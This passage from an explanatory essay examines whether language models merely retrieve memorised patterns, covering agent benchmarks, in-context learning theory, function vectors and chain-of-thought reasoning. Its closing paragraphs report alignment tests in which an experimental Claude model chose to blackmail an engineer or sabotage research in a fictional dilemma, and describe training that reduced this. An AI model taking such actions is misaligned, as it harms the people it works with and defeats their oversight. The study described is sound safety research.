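GPT-5.4 had scored at most 11.2% in any of these languages in the first study, but now it solved almost everything. Its weights were frozen both times, so the first study had measured what the model could do with a few attempts and little feedback, which was far less than it could do with its own tests and notes.

The best agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, although nothing in the instructions had suggested this. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed every check. The generator could name memory cells and reuse pieces of arithmetic, which a human or a model would otherwise have to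 track through thousands of symbols.

The two studies together give a rough breakdown of GPT-5.4's progress on Brainfuck. With the documentation and one attempt, it solved 2 of the 80 problems. With up to five rounds of error messages, it solved 5. As an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly, it solved 29, and 79 when it could also use generators. The generators worked about as well in JavaScript and Rust as in Python.

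The agents had to build their generators and then find and fix the errors in them. This is closer to what Chollet calls assembling a new program from existing pieces than to filling in a template. One could still call it retrieval, since the agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one by using Python, one of the most familiar languages. Sharma and colleagues also could not inspect the training data, so they don't claim that the languages were new to the models.

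Another experiment tested whether weaker models lacked the idea or the ability to carry it out. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them a written description of the strategy and, in a separate test, a small library of helper code as well, with no solved problems in it. On Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems without help, 12 with the description and 64 with the library. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, 8 and 53, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. The description made little difference, so Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have lacked the ability to build the tools, though they could use them on new problems once they had them.

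The agents' results also conflict with Chollet's claim that an LLM's success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex it is. All six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many public projects. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Shakespeare, the rarest of the languages. Brainfuck was hard mainly because its programs are long and easy to break.

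However, the results support Chollet's warning that high scores on familiar tasks can hide a lack of adaptability. Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing errors in well-known Python projects. In the rare languages, Kimi averaged 11.3% and Opus averaged 86.9%. The agents ran in different software, which may account for part of the gap, but Opus did about as well when Sharma and colleagues tested it in the software Kimi used.

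### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In November 2026, Google researchers tested newer models on questions that most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 136 groups of four questions. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Some are about text, such as reversing or editing a sequence, and 58% include an image, such as coffee mugs to count. At least three out of four people had to answer the first question in each group correctly.

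The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to estimate two scores: the usual accuracy, which is the chance that a single answer is right, and the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it tries each of the four versions four times. The last two columns of the table give this stricter score for the questions on mathematics and following symbolic rules, first at the models' highest reasoning effort and then at a low one.

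| Model | Single answers | All sixteen | Rules and mathematics, highest effort | Rules and mathematics, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 72.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had an accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have had a 70% chance of getting sixteen right answers in a row. The actual figure was higher, at 92.4%, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time.

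Stock answers now account for a small share of errors. Kelly and colleagues used another LLM to sort the wrong answers by cause. In 8% of them, or under 1% of all answers from the 18 models, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Many of the questions, such as counting mugs, have no familiar version, so the rate must be higher on those that do. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which has little to do with retrieving a memorised answer.

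People made the same kind of mistake. Three of the four people who tried a question about an event that never happened named a real treaty. Falling back on a familiar answer therefore does not show that a system can only retrieve patterns.

The four versions of each question also provide evidence about how general the models' methods are. A model without the necessary skill should fail all four versions, and one with a fully reliable procedure should pass them all. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the questions with any errors had an error on only one version, and failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others.

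That would fit either narrow rules with occasional gaps or a general skill that fails on an unusually difficult image. Different models tended to fail the same version. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers. The models may share a gap in their training, or that question may be harder in a way the researchers missed.

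The questions about rules and mathematics in *Humanity's First Exam* are its closest to the word reversals and ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression*. GPT-6.2 Astra is almost perfectly consistent on these questions at its highest effort. The exam doesn't vary how probable the right answers are, so it can't show that probability no longer matters, but this consistency leaves little room for a large effect on tasks this easy.

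GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell to 57.2% at low effort, when it wrote very little reasoning before answering. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, fell from 69.6% to 2.2% on these questions when it wrote no reasoning at all. Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed, but its low setting still allowed hundreds of words of reasoning. These results support Chollet's distinction between base LLMs and systems that reason during the test. A model that is unreliable when it answers directly can become reliable when it writes out intermediate steps, even though its weights stay the same. The section on reasoning and search examines this effect.

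A model can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly among the smallest models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different one as its final answer. These models failed to use a result they already had, which neither a missing rule nor a memorised answer explains well.

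GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on the sixteen-answer measure, far below GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test was partly selected to be hard for GPT-5.5. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a small panel of models got it wrong, and GPT-5.5 was on that panel. Because the test collects known weak points, error rates on it are probably higher than on everyday questions.

### A formula that seems to prove the database view

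Most research on reasoning in LLMs examines their answers because, as Song and colleagues note, the models' inner workings remain largely opaque. But the mathematics of training gives an exact result about how a finished model depends on its training examples.

A kernel machine is a model that keeps its training examples. To predict the answer for a new input, it measures how similar the input is to each stored example, multiplies each similarity by a weight for that example, and adds up the results. A kernel machine is therefore close to a literal database. The output of any network trained by gradient descent can be written in a similar form.

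Suppose that the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small. Let g(x) be the list of numbers that gives how much the model's output for an input x would change with each of its weights. At each moment, training example i pushes the weights in the direction of g(xᵢ), with a strength that depends on how wrong the model still is about that example. If eᵢ is the slope of the loss for example i, meaning how fast the loss grows as the output rises, the weights change at the rate

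dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ · g(xᵢ)

Changing the weights also changes the output for every other input x. To find how fast, one multiplies each entry of g(x) by the rate of change of the matching weight and adds up the products. The result contains the product g(x) · g(xᵢ), which is large if the same weights affect the outputs for x and xᵢ in the same way. Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives

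final output for x = starting output for x − (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ · [g(x) · g(xᵢ)] dt

The product in square brackets measures similarity at one moment in training. The path kernel, used earlier to compare digit images, adds up this similarity over all of training. In the formula, the final output is a starting value plus one contribution from each training example. Real training takes steps of a finite size, so in practice the formula is approximate.

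This does not prove that a neural network is a store of examples, as a very small model shows. The model f(x) = ax starts with a at zero and learns from a single example, that doubling 1 gives 2. Training sets a to 2. The output changes with a at a rate of x, so the similarity between x and the training example is x times 1, or just x. The formula then describes the model's answer for 1,000 as the stored answer, 2, multiplied by a similarity of 1,000, which gives the correct answer of 2,000.

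The finished model contains one number and doubles any number it is given, so it has learned a general procedure. The formula holds for this model, but it would also hold for one that had memorised a table of answers, so we can't use it to tell whether a given model has learned a procedure or memorised answers.

The finished network doesn't contain the items in the formula either. Calculating the contributions would require the training examples and a record of how the network's weights changed during training. An ordinary kernel machine gives each stored example a fixed weight, but here an example's weight can vary with each new input. The similarity depends on what the network has learned, so two texts with no words in common can be similar if they call for the same operation.

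The size of each training document's contribution would be more informative. If a model's answer to 4357 + 8936 depended mainly on documents containing that sum, it would probably be stored. Large contributions from sums whose last digits are also 7 and 6 would suggest a narrow rule. Roughly equal contributions from worked additions with all kinds of numbers would suggest a general procedure, although many overlapping narrow rules could produce a similar pattern.

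## How a frozen model learns from its prompt

We can write an LLM as f(context, x; θ*), where x is the question and the context is whatever comes before it in the prompt. Each context then gives a different function of x. After "chat → cat, pain → bread, chien →", a model should write "dog". If the examples had paired French nouns with their plurals, the same weights should produce "chiens".

Chollet accepts all of this. The disagreement is over whether a model can only use the context to select a function it stored in training, or can also use it to construct one it never stored.

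### One attention layer by hand

Transformers use a mechanism called attention to move information from the context to the question. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. It then compares the last token's query with each earlier token's key by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. This sum is written key · query. In the simplest version, linear attention, the output is the sum of the earlier tokens' values, each multiplied by that token's key · query.

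This sum can be identical to a step of learning. Suppose the context contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to find weights w so that w · xᵢ is close to yᵢ. Take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, and start with w at zero. Every prediction is then 0, the gradient of the loss is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

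w · x = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A linear attention layer computes exactly this if its keys are the inputs xᵢ, its values are ηyᵢ and its query is x.

Let η be 1, and let the context contain (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1. Comparing the query (3, 1) with the two context inputs gives 3 and 1, so the output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the answers in the context change to −1 and 4, the output is −1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 1. The layer's weights are the same both times, but for a query (a, b) it computes 2a − b in the first case and −a + 4b in the second.

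The formula has the same form as the one for the kernel machines described earlier, but here the examples are in the prompt, where a user can replace them at any time. Attention may be a kind of lookup, but part of what it looks up can change after training.

One step was enough here only because the two example inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. If we add a third pair that also fits 2a − b, (1, 1) → 1, one step gives 9 instead of the correct 5. Repeating smaller steps fixes this. With η = 0.5, five steps give about 4.97. A transformer can take several steps by using several layers.

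### From one layer to a real transformer

The derivation comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, who also checked whether training produces such a layer. They trained a single linear attention layer on an endless supply of random regression tasks, each with ten inputs and ten examples. Its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from a change of scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one step of gradient descent on random linear tasks of this kind.

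Standard attention uses softmax to turn the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. In the example above, 3 and 1 become 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.64. A weighted average of 2 and −1 can't be more than 2, so a softmax layer with the same keys, values and queries can't reproduce the gradient step's result of 5. Trained softmax models still behaved much like gradient descent, but the match was less close.

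Ordinary prompts also put each example's input and answer in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on this format, it did as well as one step of gradient descent, apparently by using the first layer to join each input to its answer. They say that their findings are restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems, and that gradient descent may be one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning.

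Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general result. Each block of a transformer has an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. Let W be that network's first set of weights, a the attention layer's output for the question alone, and a′ its output when the context is present. Then

W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / |a|²

To see why, we can replace each item with a single number. If W is 3 and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 4, the product rises from 6 to 12. Doubling W to 6 without the context would also give 12. A frozen model with a context therefore gives the same output as a model with slightly different weights and no context.

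The model never computes or stores ΔW. The equivalence also holds for untrained networks and meaningless prompts, so it doesn't show that the change is useful. Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of adding tokens one by one as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written that way. Their evidence of real learning comes from linear regression experiments, where the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from training the weights on the same examples.

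The proof says nothing about how many useful functions a context can produce.

### Chollet and Greenblatt

*Deep Learning with Python* claims there is "overwhelming evidence" for the retrieval view of in-context learning. An ordinary LLM's internal calculations change with the context even though its weights don't, so Chollet's statement in the interview with Patel that its "state is not adapting to the task at hand" is wrong if taken literally. His more defensible claim is that this change only determines which stored function the model uses.

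Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). He had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each of 100 ARC puzzles, and selected from the programs that gave the right output for all of a puzzle's examples. The method solved half of the puzzles. Greenblatt argued that at least one of these claims must therefore be false:

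1. Solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning on each one.
2. Selecting from several thousand programs does not count as learning.
3. Current LLMs never learn while running.

Greenblatt rejects the third. Selection can only work if a correct program is among the candidates, and a few thousand random Python programs would practically never include one. If one program in 5,000 is correct, 8,000 attempts have about an 80% chance of including a correct one. Reading the examples must therefore have brought GPT-4o fairly close to the answer. He concedes that this learning is much weaker than a person's, since he needed thousands of attempts. His conclusion would not follow if GPT-4o had been trained on solutions to the test puzzles, which he considers very unlikely.

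The argument shows that the examples steered GPT-4o towards the right program, but Chollet can accept that too. GPT-4o might have retrieved common grid operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an outline, and combined them more or less at random until one combination passed the check. Chollet has also described LLMs and program search as two ends of one spectrum, with LLMs doing a shallow search over a vast number of stored programs and program search making deep combinations of a few simple ones. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about how much a model can assemble between reading the examples and answering.

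Chollet later made an exception for o3, but not for GPT-4o, the model Greenblatt used. In a December 2024 statement reproduced by Willison (2024), he said that o3's ability to adapt to novel tasks was "never seen before in the GPT-family models".

Outsiders don't know exactly what GPT-4o was trained on, so they can't tell which puzzles resembled its training data. Several researchers have avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on numbers instead of text.

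### Learning functions that were not in the training data

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of 20 inputs. Each prompt listed inputs and answers for a new random function, and the model predicted each answer from the pairs before it. Training covered 32 million functions. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. The model's error on new functions was 0.02 after 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine such a function, and 0.0006 after 40.

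A store of memorised functions can't explain this. If the model had picked the best match among the 32 million, its error would have been about 0.2. In another experiment, Garg and colleagues trained a model on only 10,000 functions, and its error was similar, even though the best match would have given an error of about 0.5. Working out from the examples how to blend stored functions would be just as hard as the original regression problem, even though the right blend of 20 could produce any linear function.

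The model also wasn't copying the answers of similar examples. Its error after 40 examples was still only 0.004 when the examples all came from one region of the input space and the question usually came from another. But tripling the size of the inputs raised the error to 0.58, and dividing it by three raised the error to 0.30. The procedure the model had learned worked for new functions, but only for inputs of roughly the size it had trained on.

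Garg and colleagues had similar success with more complicated functions. They tested a transformer on random decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Given 100 examples from a tree, the transformer had an error of 0.12, while XGBoost, a standard program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62. The comparison favours the transformer because it had been trained on exactly this type of tree.

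Chollet could describe linear regression as a stored program that takes the examples as its input, and training did put that program into the weights. But then a model that only retrieves stored programs can still learn a function it has never encountered, so it doesn't follow that it must fail on new tasks. How much it can learn depends on how general its stored programs are.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

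In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when a model learns a general procedure rather than memorising its training tasks. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, with random noise added to the answers. They varied the number of different functions in training and compared each model with two ideal methods.

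One method uses only the functions from training. It averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−S / 2σ²)

where S is the sum of that function's squared errors on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A function with S = 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one with S = 1.5. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the best match in the store, even if the true function isn't there. The other method is ridge regression, which fits a linear function directly to the examples while keeping its coefficients small, and works for any function of this type.

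With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the stored-function method, doing very well on familiar functions and badly on new ones. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training depended on a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000. Below it, more training on the same functions pushed the model towards the stored-function method, while above it, more training pushed the model towards ridge regression and made it better on functions it had never seen.

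This counts against the claim that a fitted curve can only retrieve. The stored-function method gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so a perfect optimiser would have found it. The transformers above the threshold instead learned the general method, even though its training loss was slightly higher.

The threshold was higher for larger models, perhaps because they have more room to memorise. For a smaller transformer it was only about 2,900 functions, and penalising large weights also lowered it. The new functions in these tests came from the same distribution as the training functions, so the model only had to generalise within a familiar family.

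### Combining two familiar families

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested a transformer on functions of a kind it had not been trained on. The model was the same size as Garg and colleagues' and was trained on a mixture of straight lines and waves. Given a few points from a line or a wave, it identified which kind of function it was and continued it well. It made erratic predictions that the examples did not justify when the points came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. It did reasonably well on these sums only if one of the two made up most of the sum.

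The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 should have appeared in a billion training prompts. The model handled fairly uncommon frequencies but failed on these extreme ones. A model trained only on linear functions that ignore 18 of their 20 inputs also did poorly on linear functions that use all 20.

This is better evidence for Chollet's position than the failures on trick questions, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had trained on. A line plus a wave is a new combination of two familiar elements, and the model could not produce it. However, its training never included a sum of two families, so it had no examples from which to learn how to combine them. Ordinary text contains many combined tasks, such as translating a passage and shortening it, and an LLM might learn a more general way to combine tasks from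 these examples. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment with a model that processes numbers as tokens, as an LLM would, but could not get it to train properly.

### Switching on a stored task

Each attention layer has several units, called heads, that work in parallel. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of the task inside LLMs trained on text. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lists of word pairs such as "hot" and "cold". They then shuffled the answers so that the pairs no longer showed any task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on intact lists. If this made the right answer much more probable, that head carried information about the task.

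Ten of GPT-J's 448 heads had the strongest effects across many tasks. Adding together their average outputs for one task gives a single list of numbers, the function vector. The researchers then gave the models a new word with no examples and added the vector to their internal calculations about a third of the way through the network. These are the average results for six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French:

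| Model | No examples | No examples, with the function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only words the models got right when given ten examples, so the last column shows how much of that ability the vector restored. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text that introduced a word and ended with "means", GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

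Adding the vector in the last layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than performing the task itself. This closely resembles Chollet's description of a prompt as the address of a stored program.

But their choice of tasks made this result likely. Ten examples can't teach a model the capital of a country that isn't among them, so the answer has to come from training. The experiment shows how a model retrieves a task it already has, but doesn't rule out that it learns other tasks differently. Adding the vectors for simple tasks also sometimes produced a vector that triggered a more complex task, which is a limited form of the recombination that Yadlowsky and colleagues' model lacked.

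Later work has found similar vectors by other methods. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies the relevant heads without shuffled prompts. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a "task vector" taken from the model's whole internal state instead of from selected heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compared the two kinds of vector in newer models and concluded that they capture similar information. In its experiments, however, adding a function vector did not get Google's Gemma 3 models to perform a task without examples.

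### Giving large models new information

To test in-context learning in current LLMs, researchers need material that the models have not learned. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks based on documents that experts wrote for the benchmark or took from obscure sources. The tasks include applying an unfamiliar system of rules, following a new procedure and working out a pattern from data. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), the documents average 10,400 tokens and the longest has 65,000.

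OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best model in the original tests, solved 0.9% of 1,000 of the tasks when the researchers removed the documents. Nearly all of its successes with the documents therefore depended on information in the prompt. This rules out the simplest version of the retrieval view, in which a model answers from what it memorised in training. It doesn't show that the model learned new procedures, because it could have applied a general skill, such as following written rules, to rules it had never seen. Similarly, when Gemini translated a rare language, it might have used a template from its training, as Chollet assumed, but it had to get the vocabulary from the prompt.

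Models often fail to use information in their prompts. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* tested twelve existing methods for helping models learn from CL-bench's documents and found only limited gains over putting the full document in the prompt. Missing information was rarely the reason, since the paper traced 95.5% of the detailed requirements it examined to the task or its document, mostly to explicit statements, and found only 0.4% that could not be derived from them.

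In Sharma and Chopra's tests with rare programming languages, GPT-5.4 likewise had the full documentation but solved few problems until it could run its programs freely.

### Long prompts and lost lessons

A model's context holds a limited amount of text, and the model may use that text less well as the context fills up. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Greenblatt had the impression in 2024 that GPT-4o became noticeably worse beyond about 32,000 to 40,000 tokens, which limited how many worked examples he could include. Newer models handle longer prompts, but a person learning a profession takes in far more than a prompt can hold.

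A model also loses what it learned from a context when that context is removed. In the attention example, removing the two pairs leaves a sum with no terms, and the query (3, 1) gives 0 again. Software can save notes from one session and add them to the next prompt, but the notes take up space in each prompt, and the model has to interpret them again every time.

To retain what it learned from a prompt after the prompt is removed, a model would need different weights. The equation for ΔW shows that the required change depends on the question as well as the context, so in general no single change can reproduce a context's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues were able to approximate the effect in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They calculated the exact change for up to 100 questions and fitted one fixed change to all of them. As the number of questions grew, the altered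 model's answers to new questions came close to those it had given with the full context.

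## Reasoning and search during inference

Context changes a frozen model's behaviour, and the model can write some of that context itself. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. This lets it reach answers it never stored and could not have given immediately.

### Adding one column at a time

A model that directly answers Chollet's sum, 4357 + 8936 = 13,293, writes the digits from left to right, but the first digit can depend on the last column. For example, 4357 + 5642 is 9,999, while 4357 + 5643 is 10,000. The model therefore has to work out every carry in a single pass through its layers before it writes anything.

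A model that shows its work can start from the right:

- 7 + 6 = 13. Write 3, carry 1.
- 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Write 9, carry 0.
- 3 + 9 + 0 = 12. Write 2, carry 1.
- 4 + 8 + 1 = 13. Write 13.

Each line of the written-out addition applies one rule to two digits and a carry, and the rule has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. All 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and all pairs of hundred-digit numbers, reduce to those 200 cases. A model could learn them by plain curve fitting and then correctly work out a sum unlike any in its training data, because each step would be familiar.

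Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this process as a formula. If f gives the next token for a text and · joins that token to the end of the text, then

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The weights are the same in every round. Only the text grows.

Small errors add up, however. A model that gets 99% of columns right will get 96% of four-column sums right, but only 37% of sums with a hundred columns.

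### How much the steps add

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another in a single pass. With T written steps it can do up to T of them, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what an idealised transformer can solve when the input has n tokens:

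| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Also any problem that requires tracking a state through a sequence, such as which of five shuffled cups hides a ball |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

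The gaps between the rows depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The results also concern what a model could compute with some choice of weights, and training may not find those weights.

Addition doesn't require written steps, since a circuit of fixed depth can work out all the carries at once. Written steps probably help because the column rule is much easier to learn than the parallel method. Intermediate steps also don't have to be written out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer that runs its layers repeatedly, without writing anything, can match any deterministic computation done with written steps in the same number of rounds.

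*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared how accurately three open models with no built-in reasoning phase solved maths problems when they had to answer within a few dozen tokens and when they could write out their work. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps, writing out the work raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 39.9% to 93.8%. Across all three models and two sets of maths problems, the gain was 54 to 68 percentage points. Accuracy stayed about the same as problems needed more steps in sequence if the models could write those steps out, but fell if they couldn't.

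On two multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge, written steps added less than 5 points. The models may have seen some of those questions in training, which would also reduce the benefit of the steps. On a set of short programming tasks, the smallest model's score fell from 74.4% to 45.7% when it was asked to reason first.

### Proposing, checking and revising

One wrong step can spoil everything after it, so many systems check their work and try again. In outline, the loop is:

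```
context = problem
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = model(context)
    report = check(candidate)
    if the report is "correct":
        return candidate
    context = context + candidate + report
```

The checker can be a program that runs the candidate, another model, or a person. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described checking GPT-5's answers himself in a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025). He asked for help with a proof about quantum computing and got a wrong answer. He explained how he knew it was wrong, GPT-5 gave a better one, and after a few more rounds he had what he needed. He thought the model probably couldn't write a whole research paper, but could get a researcher unstuck.

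Greenblatt's method for ARC puzzles relied on making thousands of attempts and checking each one. How well this works depends on the check. With a perfect check, the system returns the right answer whenever one of the attempts produces it. But if one in every 1,000 attempts is right and the check also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one, and making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio.

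A check helps even more if it shows what went wrong. A lock with four dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible combinations. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, finding the right combination takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial also clicks in the right position, ten attempts are always enough.

Checking a proposed solution gives the model information that is not in its weights and, for a new problem, may not be in any training text. This helps explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better in rare programming languages once it could run its programs freely. But the search can only find solutions the model proposes, and its proposals depend on its training.

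### Reasoning that stays close to its training

A model also learns how to reason from its training data, so its reasoning may fail on unfamiliar problems, like any other learned behaviour. Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) with small transformers trained from scratch on strings of letters. The two operations were the rot-13 cipher described earlier, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string.

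The models got everything right on the combinations of operations used in training. When three of the four possible combinations were in the training data and the test used the fourth, they got 0.01% right. They got none right when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four.

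The models' written steps could be right when the final answer was wrong, and vice versa. In the test on the fourth combination, the intermediate steps were correct every time, but the final answers almost never were. When the models had learned the two different operations in one order and had to apply them in the other, they wrote the steps in the old order, which was wrong. Their answers were still right every time because the order does not affect the result.

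Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiment is good evidence that writing out steps doesn't by itself give a model a general method. It is weaker evidence about large models, because training on at most three combinations puts little pressure on a model to learn how to combine operations in general. The regression transformers described earlier needed more than 16,000 different training tasks to learn a general method. The models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also quickly learned to handle new combinations in a further round of training, even when these made up only about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends after training two existing LLMs, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same kind of data.

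Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) examined what this teaches by giving Qwen2.5-7B the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asking for several inputs that would produce that output. One function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, and the last digit with its difference from the first. If the output is 22, a solver can work out that the two digits must differ by 2 and write down 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and test each one.

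Training used 18 functions, outputs of four to six digits, and two answers per problem. The model then scored about 91% on six functions it had never seen and used derivation 85% of the time, so it had learned something more general than the 18 functions.

The harder tests kept the same format but asked for more answers, used longer outputs, or used functions that change the length of the string. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was to ask for more answers. On the length-changing functions, accuracy dropped to 6% and the share of derivation dropped to 48%, so the model often stopped using a good method. In most failures, the model guessed strings until it ran out of tokens.

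Pang and Wang could partly predict this model's strategy from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning. This suggests that it often committed to a strategy before analysing the function.

Giving half of the training problems a single right answer helped. This is surprising because the tests asked for several answers, so the new problems were less like them. Pang and Wang explain that derivation rules out many candidates at once, while a guess rules out only one. When only one of a million six-digit strings is right, guessing hardly ever earns a reward, so training favours derivation more strongly. On the length-changing functions, derivation rose to 92% and accuracy to 25%. Two repeats gave similar results. Adding more functions of the original kind did not help.

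Even so, the score was only a quarter of the maximum. A model trained with a higher share of single-answer problems used derivation even more often but was less accurate, partly because it made more mistakes in carrying out the method. Choosing the right strategy and executing it are separate skills, and a model can fail at either on unfamiliar problems.

### Training that carries over

In other experiments, training on narrow, artificial problems improved performance on quite different ones. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 8 billion weights on three types of inference. For deduction, the models found values that make a logical formula true. For induction, they continued a sequence of numbers, and for abduction, they worked backwards from a conclusion to the facts that would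 explain it. The problems contained only symbols and numbers, and larger models wrote the worked solutions.

Cao and colleagues then tested the models on ordinary-language tasks such as detective puzzles and judging claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6 percentage points. On average, deduction helped most and abduction helped least.

That figure is the best result from many combinations of model, method and training data. Training on deduction often improved the other two skills, but training on abduction rarely did. Training on all three skills together worked less well on the ordinary-language tasks than training on any one skill.

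The smaller models had the best averages on those tasks when they were trained on solutions written by Llama 3.3 70B, which solved only 33% of the deduction problems in the test set. The researchers removed very short solutions but not incorrect ones. So the smaller models probably learned how to set out an argument more than they learned a reliable logical procedure, and this still helped them in a new domain.

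Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a similar pattern when training a model to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe tests that put Claude in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by, for example, blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. An experimental version of Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and its reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%.

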